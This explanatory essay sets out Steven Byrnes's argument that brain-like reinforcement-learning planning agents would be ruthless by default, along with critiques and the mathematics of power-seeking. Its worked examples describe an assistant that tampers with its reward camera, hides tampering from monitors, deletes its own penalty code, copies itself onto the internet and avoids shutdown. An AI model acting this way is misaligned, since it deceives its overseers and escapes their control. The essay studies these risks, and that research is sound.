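# Would brain-like AI agents be ruthless by default?

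## The claim and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. In planning, a program predicts the results of different courses of action and chooses among them. Some researchers hope to combine the two in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do the full range of human intellectual work, and some of them want to model its design on the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety with a focus on brain algorithms, argues that such a machine would be ruthless. It would not care about people for their own sake, and it would be honest with them only when honesty served its goals.

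The claim is that a capable agent that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning and planning will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) applies this claim to artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI well beyond human ability. He expects such a system to lie, cheat and steal whenever it gains by doing so, and not to care whether anyone, including its programmers, lives or dies.

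Byrnes uses "capable" to mean systems that could found a company and run it for years without human help, or invent a new field of science. He limits the claim to one family of algorithms. He agrees that ruthlessness would be a very odd thing to expect of a mind picked at random, and he makes no claim about the true nature of intelligence. He also doesn't think ruthlessness is always bad, and is happy for a chess program to have it.

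### The parts of a planning agent

Take a woman on the first day of a new job, in a part of town she doesn't know, who gets hungry at noon.

Her *world model* is what she has learned about how things work, such as how streets connect, how long queues get at half past twelve, and how wet people get in the rain without umbrellas. It lets her predict what would happen if she turned left out of the building. *Planning* is using those predictions to choose what to do. She considers the noodle bar, the supermarket and skipping lunch, predicts roughly how each would turn out, and picks the best option.

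Judging one outcome better than another starts with the *reward function*, a fixed rule that scores how good or bad what just happened is. Food when hungry is good and a burnt tongue is bad. She didn't choose this rule and can't change it by reasoning. In a machine, programmers write it as code. But the reward function only scores what has already happened, and at five past twelve she has eaten nothing. To choose between left and right, she needs a forecast. This comes from the *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or a plan will bring. Because of it, the smell at the noodle bar's door strikes her as good news even though she hasn't eaten yet.

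Engineers also call the value function the critic, and the part that selects actions the actor. In *actor-critic learning* both improve from the same signal, which is the gap between what the critic forecast and what then happened. The usual textbook form is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate for the situation she was in, r is the reward she has just received, V(s′) is the estimate for her current situation, and γ is a number, usually a little below one, that makes distant rewards count for less. This example sets γ to one for simplicity. If the critic's estimate at the noodle bar's door is 6, and the meal then gives a reward of 9 with no further reward to come, the surprise δ is 3. If the critic corrects a third of its error each time, its estimate for the door rises to 7.

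The next day she reaches the street corner, which her critic rates at 4, and walks on to the door. She has eaten nothing yet, so r is zero, but the door is now worth 7, so the surprise is again 3. The corner's value rises to 5. Value so spreads backward from the meal to the steps that lead to it, while the actor becomes more likely to turn left.

A *planning agent*, as the claim uses the term, adds the world model to this, so it can apply the critic to situations it has only imagined. The woman can picture the door and get the critic's score for it without picturing every mouthful. Byrnes describes *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical general AI that works by the brain's principles of learning and planning, as more or less an actor-critic agent with a world model.

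At any moment, the agent pursues whatever its critic rates highly, which can differ from what the reward function would reward. For example, a wonderful smell will draw someone into a restaurant with terrible food at least once.

In *imitative learning*, an agent instead predicts what others would do and does the same. Suppose a second newcomer ignores his hunger and copies his colleagues, whom he has watched for so long that he can predict what one of them would do in any given situation. He goes out at half past twelve because they do. They leave each other's sandwiches alone in the office fridge, so he does too, without weighing up whether to take one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get their first and longest training this way. They learn to predict the next piece of mostly human text, and then they output the prediction.

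If Byrnes is right, no real person could learn the way this second newcomer does. Predicting what someone will say means predicting sounds, while saying it oneself means sending commands to the larynx, and nothing in the brain mechanically converts one into the other. Ordinary human copying must therefore work some other way.

Byrnes counts the brain itself as a planning agent. He made the case in a series of posts, and *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* summarizes his later revisions. In his account, the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, holds almost no knowledge at birth and builds its world model by learning within a lifetime. The reward function consists of innate drives, which he places mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep below the cortex. Every human desire, including the desire for justice, would come directly or indirectly from those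 drives. He argues that MuZero, a program that learns to play games by building a model and planning with it, would act at random and never take up a cause if programmers set its reward to zero forever. He also points to rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. The rodent findings are good evidence that the hypothalamus contains social drives, but weaker evidence that the cortex starts out blank. Byrnes says most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would reject the claim about the cortex, since they think evolution built specialized modules into the mind. The forecast about machines could hold even if he is wrong about much of this, because it depends only on an AI having a learned planner and a reward function that somebody has to write.

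### Goals, perfection, ruthlessness and power

Discussions of the claim often conflate four properties that can occur separately. The example of a colleague's labeled sandwich in the office fridge helps to distinguish them.

The woman is *goal-directed* if she chooses actions for where they lead. Her wish to have eaten by one o'clock is a *consequentialist preference*, a preference about how the world ends up. She may also have preferences about what she does along the way, such as not taking other people's food. Byrnes says that humans have a mix of both kinds, and that societies of such humans still developed language, science and a world economy. As far as he knows, brain-like AGI could have a similar mix, but he says nobody has worked out how to bring this about.

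A *perfect optimizer* would find a plan that gets the best possible lunch. No real agent does that. Trained agents fall well short of maximizing their reward, and people sometimes object to the claim for this reason. But an agent can make mistakes and behave inconsistently without caring about the people it harms. A thief who forgets about the security camera, for example, is a poor optimizer but still steals someone's lunch.

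The newcomer is *ruthless* if her scoring includes no concern for the colleague. She has nothing against the colleague, but she sees the sandwich only as food that comes with some chance of getting caught. She might leave it alone for years because the risk is a bad one, and an observer couldn't tell her from an honest employee until the camera broke and she took it. This makes ruthlessness hard to measure from behavior, since an agent that only calculates its own risk can behave as well under supervision as one that cares about others.

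*Seeking power* means pursuing things like money, a key to the kitchen or the manager's favor, which help with many other aims. These are *instrumental goals*, things an agent wants because they help it get something else. They appeal mostly to agents that care about the fairly distant future, which Byrnes puts at weeks, months or longer, because their benefits take time to arrive. A ruthless person who wants only today's lunch has little use for power, while a kind person might campaign for a seat on the staff committee to get everybody a canteen. Byrnes accepts that not every motivation leads to power-seeking, but he thinks it becomes likely in very capable agents with consequentialist preferences.

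Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) also take the argument in separate steps. In *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they argue first that superintelligent AI will very likely behave in a goal-oriented way, and then that it will very likely pursue the wrong goals. Someone could accept the first step and reject the second. Byrnes links the two more closely. He holds that searching for whatever scores best by any available means makes a planning agent both effective and ruthless.

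### What "by default" means

Byrnes defines "by default" as "in the absence of yet-to-be-invented techniques." His claim is therefore a forecast of what people will get if they build planning agents with the methods they now know. It would no longer apply if somebody found a method that reliably gave such an agent real concern for people.

He hopes such a method exists, and he thinks people should look for it mainly in the reward function. He thinks upbringing matters less, because brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left the laboratory. He compares it to children who grow up, move to a distant city and adopt whatever habits suit them there, whether or not their parents approve.

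Using the word "default" could also be a way to shift the burden of proof. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imaginary optimist makes this complaint, and Byrnes accepts that he needs to give a positive argument. Elsewhere he lists three arguments for expecting ruthless AI. Two concern competition, and the third, "the training argument," concerns what reinforcement learning and planning produce. He considers the training argument very strong but grants that none of the three is an airtight proof.

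Many people who worry about AI don't accept the conclusion. Byrnes describes, in what he calls a caricature, a larger and less pessimistic camp than his own that puts the chance of human extinction from AI between 5 and 50 percent. Its members see ruthless superintelligence as an odd hypothetical, or as something that would come about only through a race between developers, gross carelessness or malice. His own camp considers a 50 percent chance of human survival wildly optimistic.

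Nobody has built a brain-like AGI yet. Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent one will arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he allows that it could take more or less time. Some people are working on parts of it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. Until someone builds a brain-like AGI, all the evidence has to come from simpler reinforcement-learning agents, language models, and humans, each of which differs from it in some way that might matter.

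### How the claim developed

Byrnes (2026) gives the newest statement of his views in *My AGI safety research*, dated December 4. He says he works on the same danger he was already blogging about as a hobby in 2019. It centers on a powerful learning algorithm in the cortex, which he thinks differs from language models and surpasses them. He first described the danger in full in the series "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety," published in early 2022.

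Before chatbots that mostly followed instructions in a common-sense way, Byrnes saw little need to defend one of the claim's main premises, Goodhart's law, which is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once something optimizes hard for that measure. Anyone who worked with reinforcement learning had watched programs exploit loopholes in their scoring. When those chatbots arrived, many people concluded that the problem was solved. In much of his writing since then, Byrnes has tried to explain why he thinks that conclusion doesn't apply to planning agents.

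Byrnes made the case at length in "Foom & Doom," a two-part essay of June 2025. The first part argued that brain-like AGI could arrive suddenly from a small project, and the second that giving such a system the intended motives is hard. In December 2025, he published an essay giving six reasons why arguments that alignment is hard sound alien to human intuition, and vice versa. His review of that year, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), listed the question of which reward functions are compatible with "non-ruthless-optimizers" as one line of work. The dialogue with the optimist followed in February 2026. Later that year, he restated the position as questions and answers about reinforcement learning and search, mostly setting aside language models.

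### People and language models

Two facts seem to count against this. First, most people are not ruthless. They return lost wallets and look after sick relatives, and many feel bad about lies that nobody will ever discover. Second, most language models don't behave ruthlessly most of the time. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* sought the conversation after noticing how capable the programming assistant Claude Code had become while staying friendly and "corrigible," meaning willing to let people correct it.

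Byrnes doesn't dispute either fact. He explains the first by social reward, an innate signal that responds to other people's feelings and opinions. He explains the second by imitation, since language models learn to continue text that comes mostly from people who aren't ruthless. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, he argues that adding reinforcement learning on top, as developers now do, changes the models comparatively little.

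If language models owe their abilities to imitation, their good behavior is little evidence of how planning agents would behave, so the argument depends on where those abilities come from. People are a harder case for Byrnes. By his own theory, the human brain is a planning agent, so the best-studied example of the kind of agent he warns about usually cares about others.

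## The argument from how planning agents choose actions

Byrnes starts from what a capable machine would have to achieve. An AI that founded a company and ran it for years would take many thousands of actions, and they would have to fit together. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he reasons from there to ruthlessness, in roughly these steps:

1. Random actions would almost never add up to a feat like that.
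2. So some process in the AI must find the rare actions that work.
3. Only two such processes work in practice. One searches for actions that bring about outcomes the AI wants, and the other copies what skilled humans would do.
4. Copying can't take an AI far beyond what humans have already done, so an AI that gets there must search.
5. Search uses any means that its score doesn't rule out.
6. Nobody yet knows how to write a score that rules out the means people would object to.

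If all six hold, an AI of this kind will be ruthless by default.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since people don't achieve something like a moon landing by accident. In *Foom & Doom 2*, the second half of his 2025 essay, Byrnes asks why an AI takes any given skillful action. He says that for brain-like AGI, 99 percent of the explanation is that the action is part of a plan the AI wants to carry out, and that it wants this because of its past and present rewards. For current language models, he says 99 percent of the explanation is imitation.

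Step 5 follows because a planner chooses whichever plan scores highest. The programmer's intentions matter only if they affect the score. Byrnes calls such algorithms "ruthless-ifiers." A planner given the goal that a person be happy looks for the plan most likely to make them happy, which might mean drugging them by force. Programmers have recorded many cases of simpler programs exploiting loopholes in this way.

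A planner can only use means that its model of the world includes. A chess program will never bribe its opponent, because its model contains only the board. Byrnes accepts that this makes game-playing programs harmless. He worries about agents that know as much about people, money and computers as humans do.

### Watching people teaches facts

Byrnes argues that an AI living among decent people would not pick up their decency just by watching them. In his example, an agent sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. It learns that Ahmed wants something, that people who stand there get ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. All of this goes into the agent's world model, but it makes the plan of joining the queue score higher only if the agent's critic already rates ice cream highly. Otherwise, the agent has learned how queues work but still has no reason to join one.

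Most people react differently. They may find the queue itself a little more attractive if they admire Ahmed, and less attractive if they despise him. Byrnes attributes this to innate drives in the human reward function that make people want to fit in. An agent without those drives could fully understand other people's feelings without sharing them.

The same reasoning applies to good behavior that benefits the agent. Suppose cooperation serves an agent's interests in 95 percent of situations. Byrnes says it is a mistake to expect the agent to cooperate in the other 5 percent. A crude learner might do so because it hasn't noticed the exceptions, but a capable planner that keeps learning would be good at noticing them.

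### A reward for smiles

Suppose programmers build an office assistant and reward it when its supervisor smiles. A camera watches her face, and the software gives the assistant 1 point for a smile and nothing otherwise. Honest work makes her smile four times in five, so honest help has an expected score of 0.80. The assistant could instead feed the camera a recording of her smiling. That works 99 times in 100, for a score of 0.99. The programmers foresee the trick and take away 10 points whenever they detect it. Assume for now that the assistant's critic forecasts all this correctly. If *p* is the chance of detection, tampering wins when

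$$0.99 - 10p > 0.80$$

which is true whenever *p* is below 0.019, or 1.9 percent.

The assistant can respond to the penalty by giving up tampering or by hiding it better. If it can cut the risk of detection from 5 percent to 1 percent, the score for tampering rises from 0.49 to 0.89 and exceeds the score for honest help. The penalty therefore gives the assistant a reason to avoid getting caught. A harsher penalty means the risk of detection must be lower for tampering to score higher, but even with a penalty of 1,000 points, it still does when that risk is below 0.019 percent.

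It may still keep the assistant honest for a long time. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment*, describes a scheme that relies on such calculations. People would give an AI a steady stream of reward tokens, each worth 99 percent of all the reward it could still get, so long-term plots would gain it little. If it believed that disobeying carried at least a 2 percent risk of losing the next token, and that obeying carried less than a 1 percent risk, it would always obey. But Bostrom noted that the AI might doubt that people would keep handing out tokens, and then seizing them could look safer.

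Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on the agent's outward behavior and its results, not on what the agent is thinking. He took the word from the school of psychology that studied what animals do, not what they think and feel. The smile camera is behaviorist, and he says almost every reward function in the research literature is too. He argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that capable agents trained this way will scheme, by which he means they will act cooperative while looking for chances to do something terrible.

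His reason is that a penalty for stealing and a penalty for getting caught stealing are the same signal. During training, the assistant will sometimes break a rule unnoticed and gain by it. "Follow the rules" then fits most of the rewards it has received, while "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" fits all of them. The second rule is more complicated, but Byrnes doesn't think that will stop the assistant from learning it, because programs already learn similar exceptions, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue.

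Setting traps wouldn't change what the agent wants either. Byrnes imagines a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been punished each time. If a riot then left the guards dead and the front door open, we would expect him to leave. His punishments taught him which escapes fail, but they didn't remove his desire to escape. Byrnes still recommends traps as a check, and he leaves open whether they might deter a scheming agent from misbehaving. His claim is about what the agent would do if it were sure it wouldn't be caught.

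Byrnes most often uses the example of an AI in a laboratory that secretly sends a copy of itself onto the internet. The copy gathers money and computing power, and can then help the original score well on almost anything, whether its goal is to win video games or write good scientific papers. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that many goals give an agent reason to seek power. Byrnes doesn't consider his own version of the argument conclusive, because reinforcement learning seldom finds the very best strategy in a complicated world.

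Some reward functions do depend on what happens inside the agent. Researchers have built programs with a curiosity reward, which depends on what is new to the program. Byrnes thinks human social drives also respond to thoughts, which would explain how someone can feel bad about a theft that nobody will discover. But such a reward isn't enough by itself. He thinks curiosity, for example, makes an agent harder to align.

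### Replacing the rule with a learned judge

A smile is an obviously poor stand-in for good work, so programmers might have a trained system score the work instead. David Silver, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Richard Sutton have proposed something like this. For example, a user would ask for help getting fit, and a neural network would turn their heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward. The user could then say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network.

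Byrnes replies in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the agent could raise the step count by strapping the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. A user who noticed would complain, and the complaint would correct the reward. Byrnes agrees that this works today. People normally fix reinforcement-learning programs by watching them, switching them off, changing something and training them again. He expects the method to fail once an agent can foresee being switched off and plan around it.

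Another option is to train a judge on many examples that people have labeled good or bad. Byrnes objects that an agent that can fool the people who wrote the labels can also fool a judge that learned from them. He also argues that learned judges give strange verdicts on inputs unlike their training examples, and that a strong search will find those inputs. If a clever person had years to practice and her salary depended on the score a language model gave her actions, he would expect her to become an expert at tricking the model. Programmers could penalize anything unfamiliar, but then they would lose the new ideas they wanted a planning agent for.

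Chatbot developers already use learned judges without producing schemers. Byrnes's explanation is that they use the judges only to make small adjustments to a system that got its abilities elsewhere, and that when they apply a judge too strongly, the system outputs harmless nonsense. A planning agent gets all its competent behavior from reward, so he thinks such light use of a judge would leave it unable to do much.

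The judge might also improve along with the agent. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI from human feedback, has said he is most optimistic about this kind of approach. Byrnes grants that AI assistants watching for tricks could stop a similarly capable agent from escalating far beyond small deceptions. But he doesn't think they would catch everything, so the agent would still learn to avoid getting caught. In the smile example, better monitoring raises *p*, and the assistant behaves well as long as *p* stays above the threshold. That could be very useful in practice, even if Byrnes is right about what the assistant wants.

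### Bad rewards and bad forecasts

So far the fault has been in the reward function, which gave reward for something the programmers didn't want. Researchers call this specification gaming, or outer misalignment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes one common source of it. The reward functions people write often mix what they want for its own sake with what they want only because they believe it will lead to something else they want. For example, a company might reward its assistant for arranging meetings because it believes meetings help finish work. The assistant may then arrange many meetings even when they don't help.

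An agent can also go wrong when its reward function is well designed. A planning agent evaluates imagined plans with its critic, which has learned only from past experience. When a plan is unlike anything the agent has tried, the critic has to extrapolate, and its estimate can be wrong. Researchers call this kind of error goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment.

Byrnes's clearest example is a person who has never tried an addictive drug and refuses it for fear of addiction. Their reward function would score the drug as very good, but their value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and the value function determines what they do. Some people with an addiction go further and take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is wise from their point of view, but a programmer who had written that reward function and was relying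 on it would see an agent that had bypassed its design.

An agent that never stops learning will correct most of its bad guesses, because an option is no longer unfamiliar once the agent has tried it. A diner drawn into a bad restaurant by a wonderful smell, for example, will rate the place lower after one meal. Byrnes therefore thinks that many researchers worry too much about misgeneralization in such agents.

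This remedy fails when the first attempt can't be undone, as when an agent rewrites its reward function, releases a copy of itself or builds a new AI. It also fails when the agent deliberately avoids an experience, as with the drug, because it never learns what the reward would have been. Byrnes gives a case that combines both problems. In most designs, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no effect on what the agent wants. If the programmers have never caught the office assistant tampering, the 10-point penalty may not have affected its critic. An assistant that understood its own code could delete the penalty before it applied.

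A bad guess could in principle make an agent kinder than its reward function. Byrnes generally expects it to make things worse.

### Are search and imitation the only options?

The argument depends heavily on step 3, which several readers attacked in the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Byrnes conceded one addition, conventional programming, in which people write out the rules by hand, but he doesn't think it leads to superintelligence. He said that if any other approach looked able to get there, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a reasonable guess from someone who follows the field, but it doesn't show that no other approach exists.

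Commenters suggested a few alternatives to imitation and the pursuit of a goal. An AI could think for a very long time, write down its best conclusions and then train on them. Programmers could build large conventional programs that call on language models at many points. One commenter pointed out that people learn a great deal from being surprised, which seems to be neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. This last suggestion is the easiest to answer, because surprise improves the world model, but something else still has to use that model to choose actions.

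To test the others, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People started with no science and invented all of it, and he asks whether the AIs would do something similar. They would have to decide which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, they would train on their own mistakes and build further mistakes on top, until their ideas became nonsense. If they kept what worked, their training would depend on results, and what they had first learned from humans would matter less as the centuries passed.

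He doesn't think leaving notes would solve the problem either. He pictures a line of intelligent adults from before the invention of linear algebra, each of whom gets one hour to read the notes so far and add to them. None of them would advance the subject, because it takes longer than an hour to get used to the ideas already there. He believes language models have the same trouble with a large body of new concepts that appears only in their context window and that they haven't learned through training.

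This is a good argument that sustained invention needs some check against results, but it takes a further step to conclude that the check must produce agents with no concern for people. A proof-verifying program, for example, rejects bad proofs without rewarding theft. One commenter proposed that developers keep training an AI's character for as long as it keeps learning, and put the chance that this would produce nice AIs above 50 percent. Byrnes doubts that good character would survive unlimited learning of this kind. They disagree more about what else could keep shaping an AI than about whether results must guide it.

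### Do trained agents want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, objected in 2022 to the common claim that a reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize reward. He found this claim even in textbooks. Turner argued that reward changes the agent by strengthening whatever thoughts and tendencies led up to it, which needn't have been about reward.

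Turner imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in the can. The robot is thinking about trash just before each press, so the press strengthens its trash-related tendencies. Later the robot learns that it could press the button itself. Turner saw no reason why it would, because it has come to care about putting trash away, and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons. People avoid drugs for a similar reason. Mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the reward-maximizing strategy require the agent to try everything, which no sensible agent does in the real world.

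Turner also rejected the argument that because training selects for reward, it must produce reward-seekers. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. If an agent gets reward only on reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward.

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, extends this into a general account of how values form. In this account, an agent's values are a collection of separate influences, or shards. Past reward builds each shard, which then becomes active in situations like those where it formed. Someone might have one shard for dogs, another for friends and another for finishing what they start. If an office assistant earned its first thousand rewards through honest help, before it understood cameras, it might develop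 a shard for helping. It would then judge the recording trick by the values it already had.

Turner wrote mainly about methods that adjust an agent's tendencies directly, without a world model. He expected similar conclusions for planning agents, but thought a lot might depend on how heavily the agent relies on search to choose actions.

Byrnes agrees that an agent pursues what its critic rates highly, but disagrees about what the critic would rate highly. In *Reward button alignment* he argues that a brain-like AGI would come to want the button pressed after only a few "hits," as people come to want a drug or return to a restaurant after one wonderful meal. The press always comes immediately before the reward, so the learning process easily picks it out as what matters. This requires that the AI can see the press, already understands its surroundings, and has no other drive that outweighs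 the button. In *Self-dialogue* he compares the AI to someone who thinks about wispy clouds because a machine then hands out cookies, and who would forget about the clouds if they could break into the machine.

The office assistant shows why timing and reliability matter. Every smile on camera brings 1 point, so the assistant's critic comes to value "she is smiling" at close to 1. Honest work brings a smile only four times in five, so the critic's estimate for "I have done the job well" settles at about 0.80. If flattery always makes her smile, the critic will come to rate flattery above good work, and the assistant will have learned to want smiles even though the programmers wanted it to help.

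Turner's point still affects the example, because an assistant that wants real smiles may have no interest in a recording of one. Byrnes similarly accepts that an AI that wants its button pressed wouldn't necessarily break open the wall to short the wire behind it. But if it did so once, its critic would learn how much reward that brings, and the AI would want to do it again. The calculation with the 1.9 percent threshold therefore applies to an assistant that has discovered how the recording affects its score. Before that, the assistant might pursue smiles by other means, including flattery, drugs and threats.

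More recent work gives some reasons to expect reward-seeking after all. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favors thinking about reward over behavior that earns reward without such thinking. In the model, a habit that suits one task is strengthened only by that task, while thinking about what earns reward is useful in every task. With a wide enough range of tasks, such thinking takes over even if it is very rare at the start. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, and that an agent pursuing it directly needs no roundabout reasoning to score well. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement begins. He still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training. The toy model can't settle whether it would,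 because the result depends on how common reward-seeking thoughts are at the start.

However, the argument for ruthlessness doesn't require the agent to seek reward. A robot that cares only about clearing away trash has no more concern for people than one that cares only about its button, and it might treat many of people's belongings as trash. Turner's objection defeats the claim that reinforcement-learning agents maximize reward by definition. To show that an agent would be kind, he would also need a reason to think that its training strengthens concern for people. Shard theorists can point to humans, in whom something like this evidently happens. Byrnes attributes that to social reward, which the robot doesn't have.

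### Agents that want many things, or not much

Real agents seldom have a single goal, and some critics think the argument depends mostly on imagining a machine obsessed with one number. Byrnes replies that having several goals doesn't make an AI safer unless they include some real concern for people. An AI that wanted a balanced mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer for people than one that wanted only paperclips.

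Suppose the office assistant has such concern and dislikes deceiving its supervisor, which takes 0.30 off the score of any plan that involves tampering, whether or not anyone finds out. Tampering then scores at most 0.69, and honest help wins even when detection is impossible. A weaker dislike that takes off only 0.10 leaves tampering at 0.89 and lowers the threshold from 1.9 percent to 0.9 percent. So a little concern helps, but a large enough prize outweighs it. The size of the prize an agent could win depends on its abilities, so a dislike strong enough in an office assistant might be too weak in an agent that could take over the company.

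An agent might also have no long-term goals. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning can produce such agents, and it often does. But people want AI to carry out ambitious projects over months and years, and an AI without lasting goals would be bad at that, so he expects researchers to treat the lack as a defect and keep working until they fix it. This reply depends on what developers will pay for, not on how planning algorithms work. If customers were content with agents that finish a task and stop, much of the danger would go away.

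The mixture that includes real concern is harder to get. The assistant's critic learns from the penalties it receives, and a behaviorist reward function can only penalize tampering that somebody detects. It therefore can't teach the assistant a dislike of tampering that still applies when nobody will ever know.

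## What the mathematics of power-seeking proves

An agent without this dislike might still have no interest in power. The usual argument that it would seek power goes back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and to Bostrom in 2012. They observed that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful. Suppose one AI wants to make paperclips and another wants to calculate the digits of pi. Both will do better if they stay on, get more computers and become more intelligent. It also helps both if nobody changes their goals, because an AI that stops wanting paperclips will probably stop making them. Researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*.

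Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow replies that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to get it because he would rather keep the time it would take.

Others have suspected that the idea projects a human trait onto machines. Evolution may have made people hungry for power, and AI won't share that history. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, answers that the argument doesn't depend on AI resembling humans, because power is useful for pursuing objectives whether a human or an AI has them. He takes more seriously the objection that nobody was trying to keep humans from seeking power as they evolved, and that engineers who try to do this with AI may find it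 fairly easy.

### One room or three

A small example illustrates most of the mathematics. An agent stands in front of two doors. The left door opens into a single room, where the agent will stay forever. The right door opens into a hub connected to three more rooms, and the agent can choose one to stay in forever.

Nobody knows what this agent wants, so draw a value for each of the four rooms independently from the same continuous distribution. Each room is then equally likely to be the best of the four, and three of them lie beyond the hub. The right door is therefore the best choice three times in four. With *m* rooms beyond the hub, the chance is

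$$P(\text{hub is best}) = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

which reaches 99 percent with 99 rooms. The agent doesn't need to like hubs, or power, for this to hold.

But the result depends on several assumptions. The agent has to look past the hub to the rooms behind it, which a planner that sees only one step ahead can't do. It also has to be able to choose which of those rooms it enters. If chance picks the room, the hub is worth only the average of the three, and it beats the single room half the time as long as the values are spread symmetrically around their mean. Gallow proves more generally that in a one-off decision between any two acts, desires that are random in this way are equally likely to favor either act.

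The hub must also cost nothing to enter. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent pays a toll *c* to go through the right door. The chance that the hub is still the better choice is

$$\frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$$

A toll of 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, brings this to 50.1 percent and removes almost all of the advantage. This calculation illustrates Gallow's point about the billion dollars.

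The most important assumption is that the agent's values are random. This is reasonable when we know nothing about the agent, but people who train an agent know something about what it will want.

### Power as average attainable value

Alex Turner worked on this subject before he argued that trained agents needn't want reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared in its final form in 2021, extend the hub example to a large class of environments. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which one it is in, and acts perfectly. They define the power of a state *s* as

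$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here *R* is one of the reward functions the agent might have, and V\* is the most reward it could collect starting from *s*, with later rewards discounted by γ. 𝔼 is the average over all those reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches one. A state has a lot of power, in this sense, if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

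With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (It is a coincidence of this distribution that the figure equals the chance that the hub is best.)

Turner and colleagues also want a result that doesn't depend on choosing a distribution. They take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way. If the four rooms are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign those values. The single room gets the 4 in six of them, and a room beyond the hub gets it in the other 18. When they write that "most" reward functions favor an action, they mean that more of the shuffled versions favor that action than favor the alternative.

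In many environments, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions, because shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on keeps many other states within reach. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost ends the game immediately. Turner and colleagues show that for most reward functions, an agent maximizing its long-run average reward does best to avoid the ghost, even though most of those functions are nothing like the game's actual scoring system.

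The option with more power isn't always the better choice, so their result isn't true merely by definition. In one of their examples, an agent can go to a place that leads to three end states or to a place that leads to only two of those three. The first place has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But going there is best only one time in three, because it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two end states that both places lead to.

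"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" warns that its results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Real agents seldom act perfectly or see everything that matters, and designers try to choose good reward functions.

### Agents that learn

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of perfect action with a weaker condition called retargetability. Suppose Pac-Man's possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, and an agent values them at 10, 5 and 0. The agent will choose death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. For every setting of the values that leads to death, two others lead to survival. More generally, if every setting that leads to one kind of outcome has *n* distinct rearrangements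 that lead to another kind, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second kind.

This covers many imperfect agents, including one that tries its options at random for a while and then sticks with whichever has brought the best rewards. It doesn't cover an agent that always does the same thing, or one that is too weak to respond to a change of goal. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning program called DQN couldn't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward could have sent it to the second. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that learning programs become more retargetable as they improve, since developers want programs that people can direct to many tasks.

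Planning agents of the kind Byrnes describes seem to fit the condition well. If their critic scored different outcomes highly, they would plan for those outcomes instead, whereas the newcomer who copies his colleagues has no such scores to change.

A trained agent's goals depend on its training, however, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that fit that training, meaning those for which the agent's behavior in training was the best possible. Many goals can fit the same training. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels with a coin at the far end, which fits both "get the coin" and "reach the end." When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

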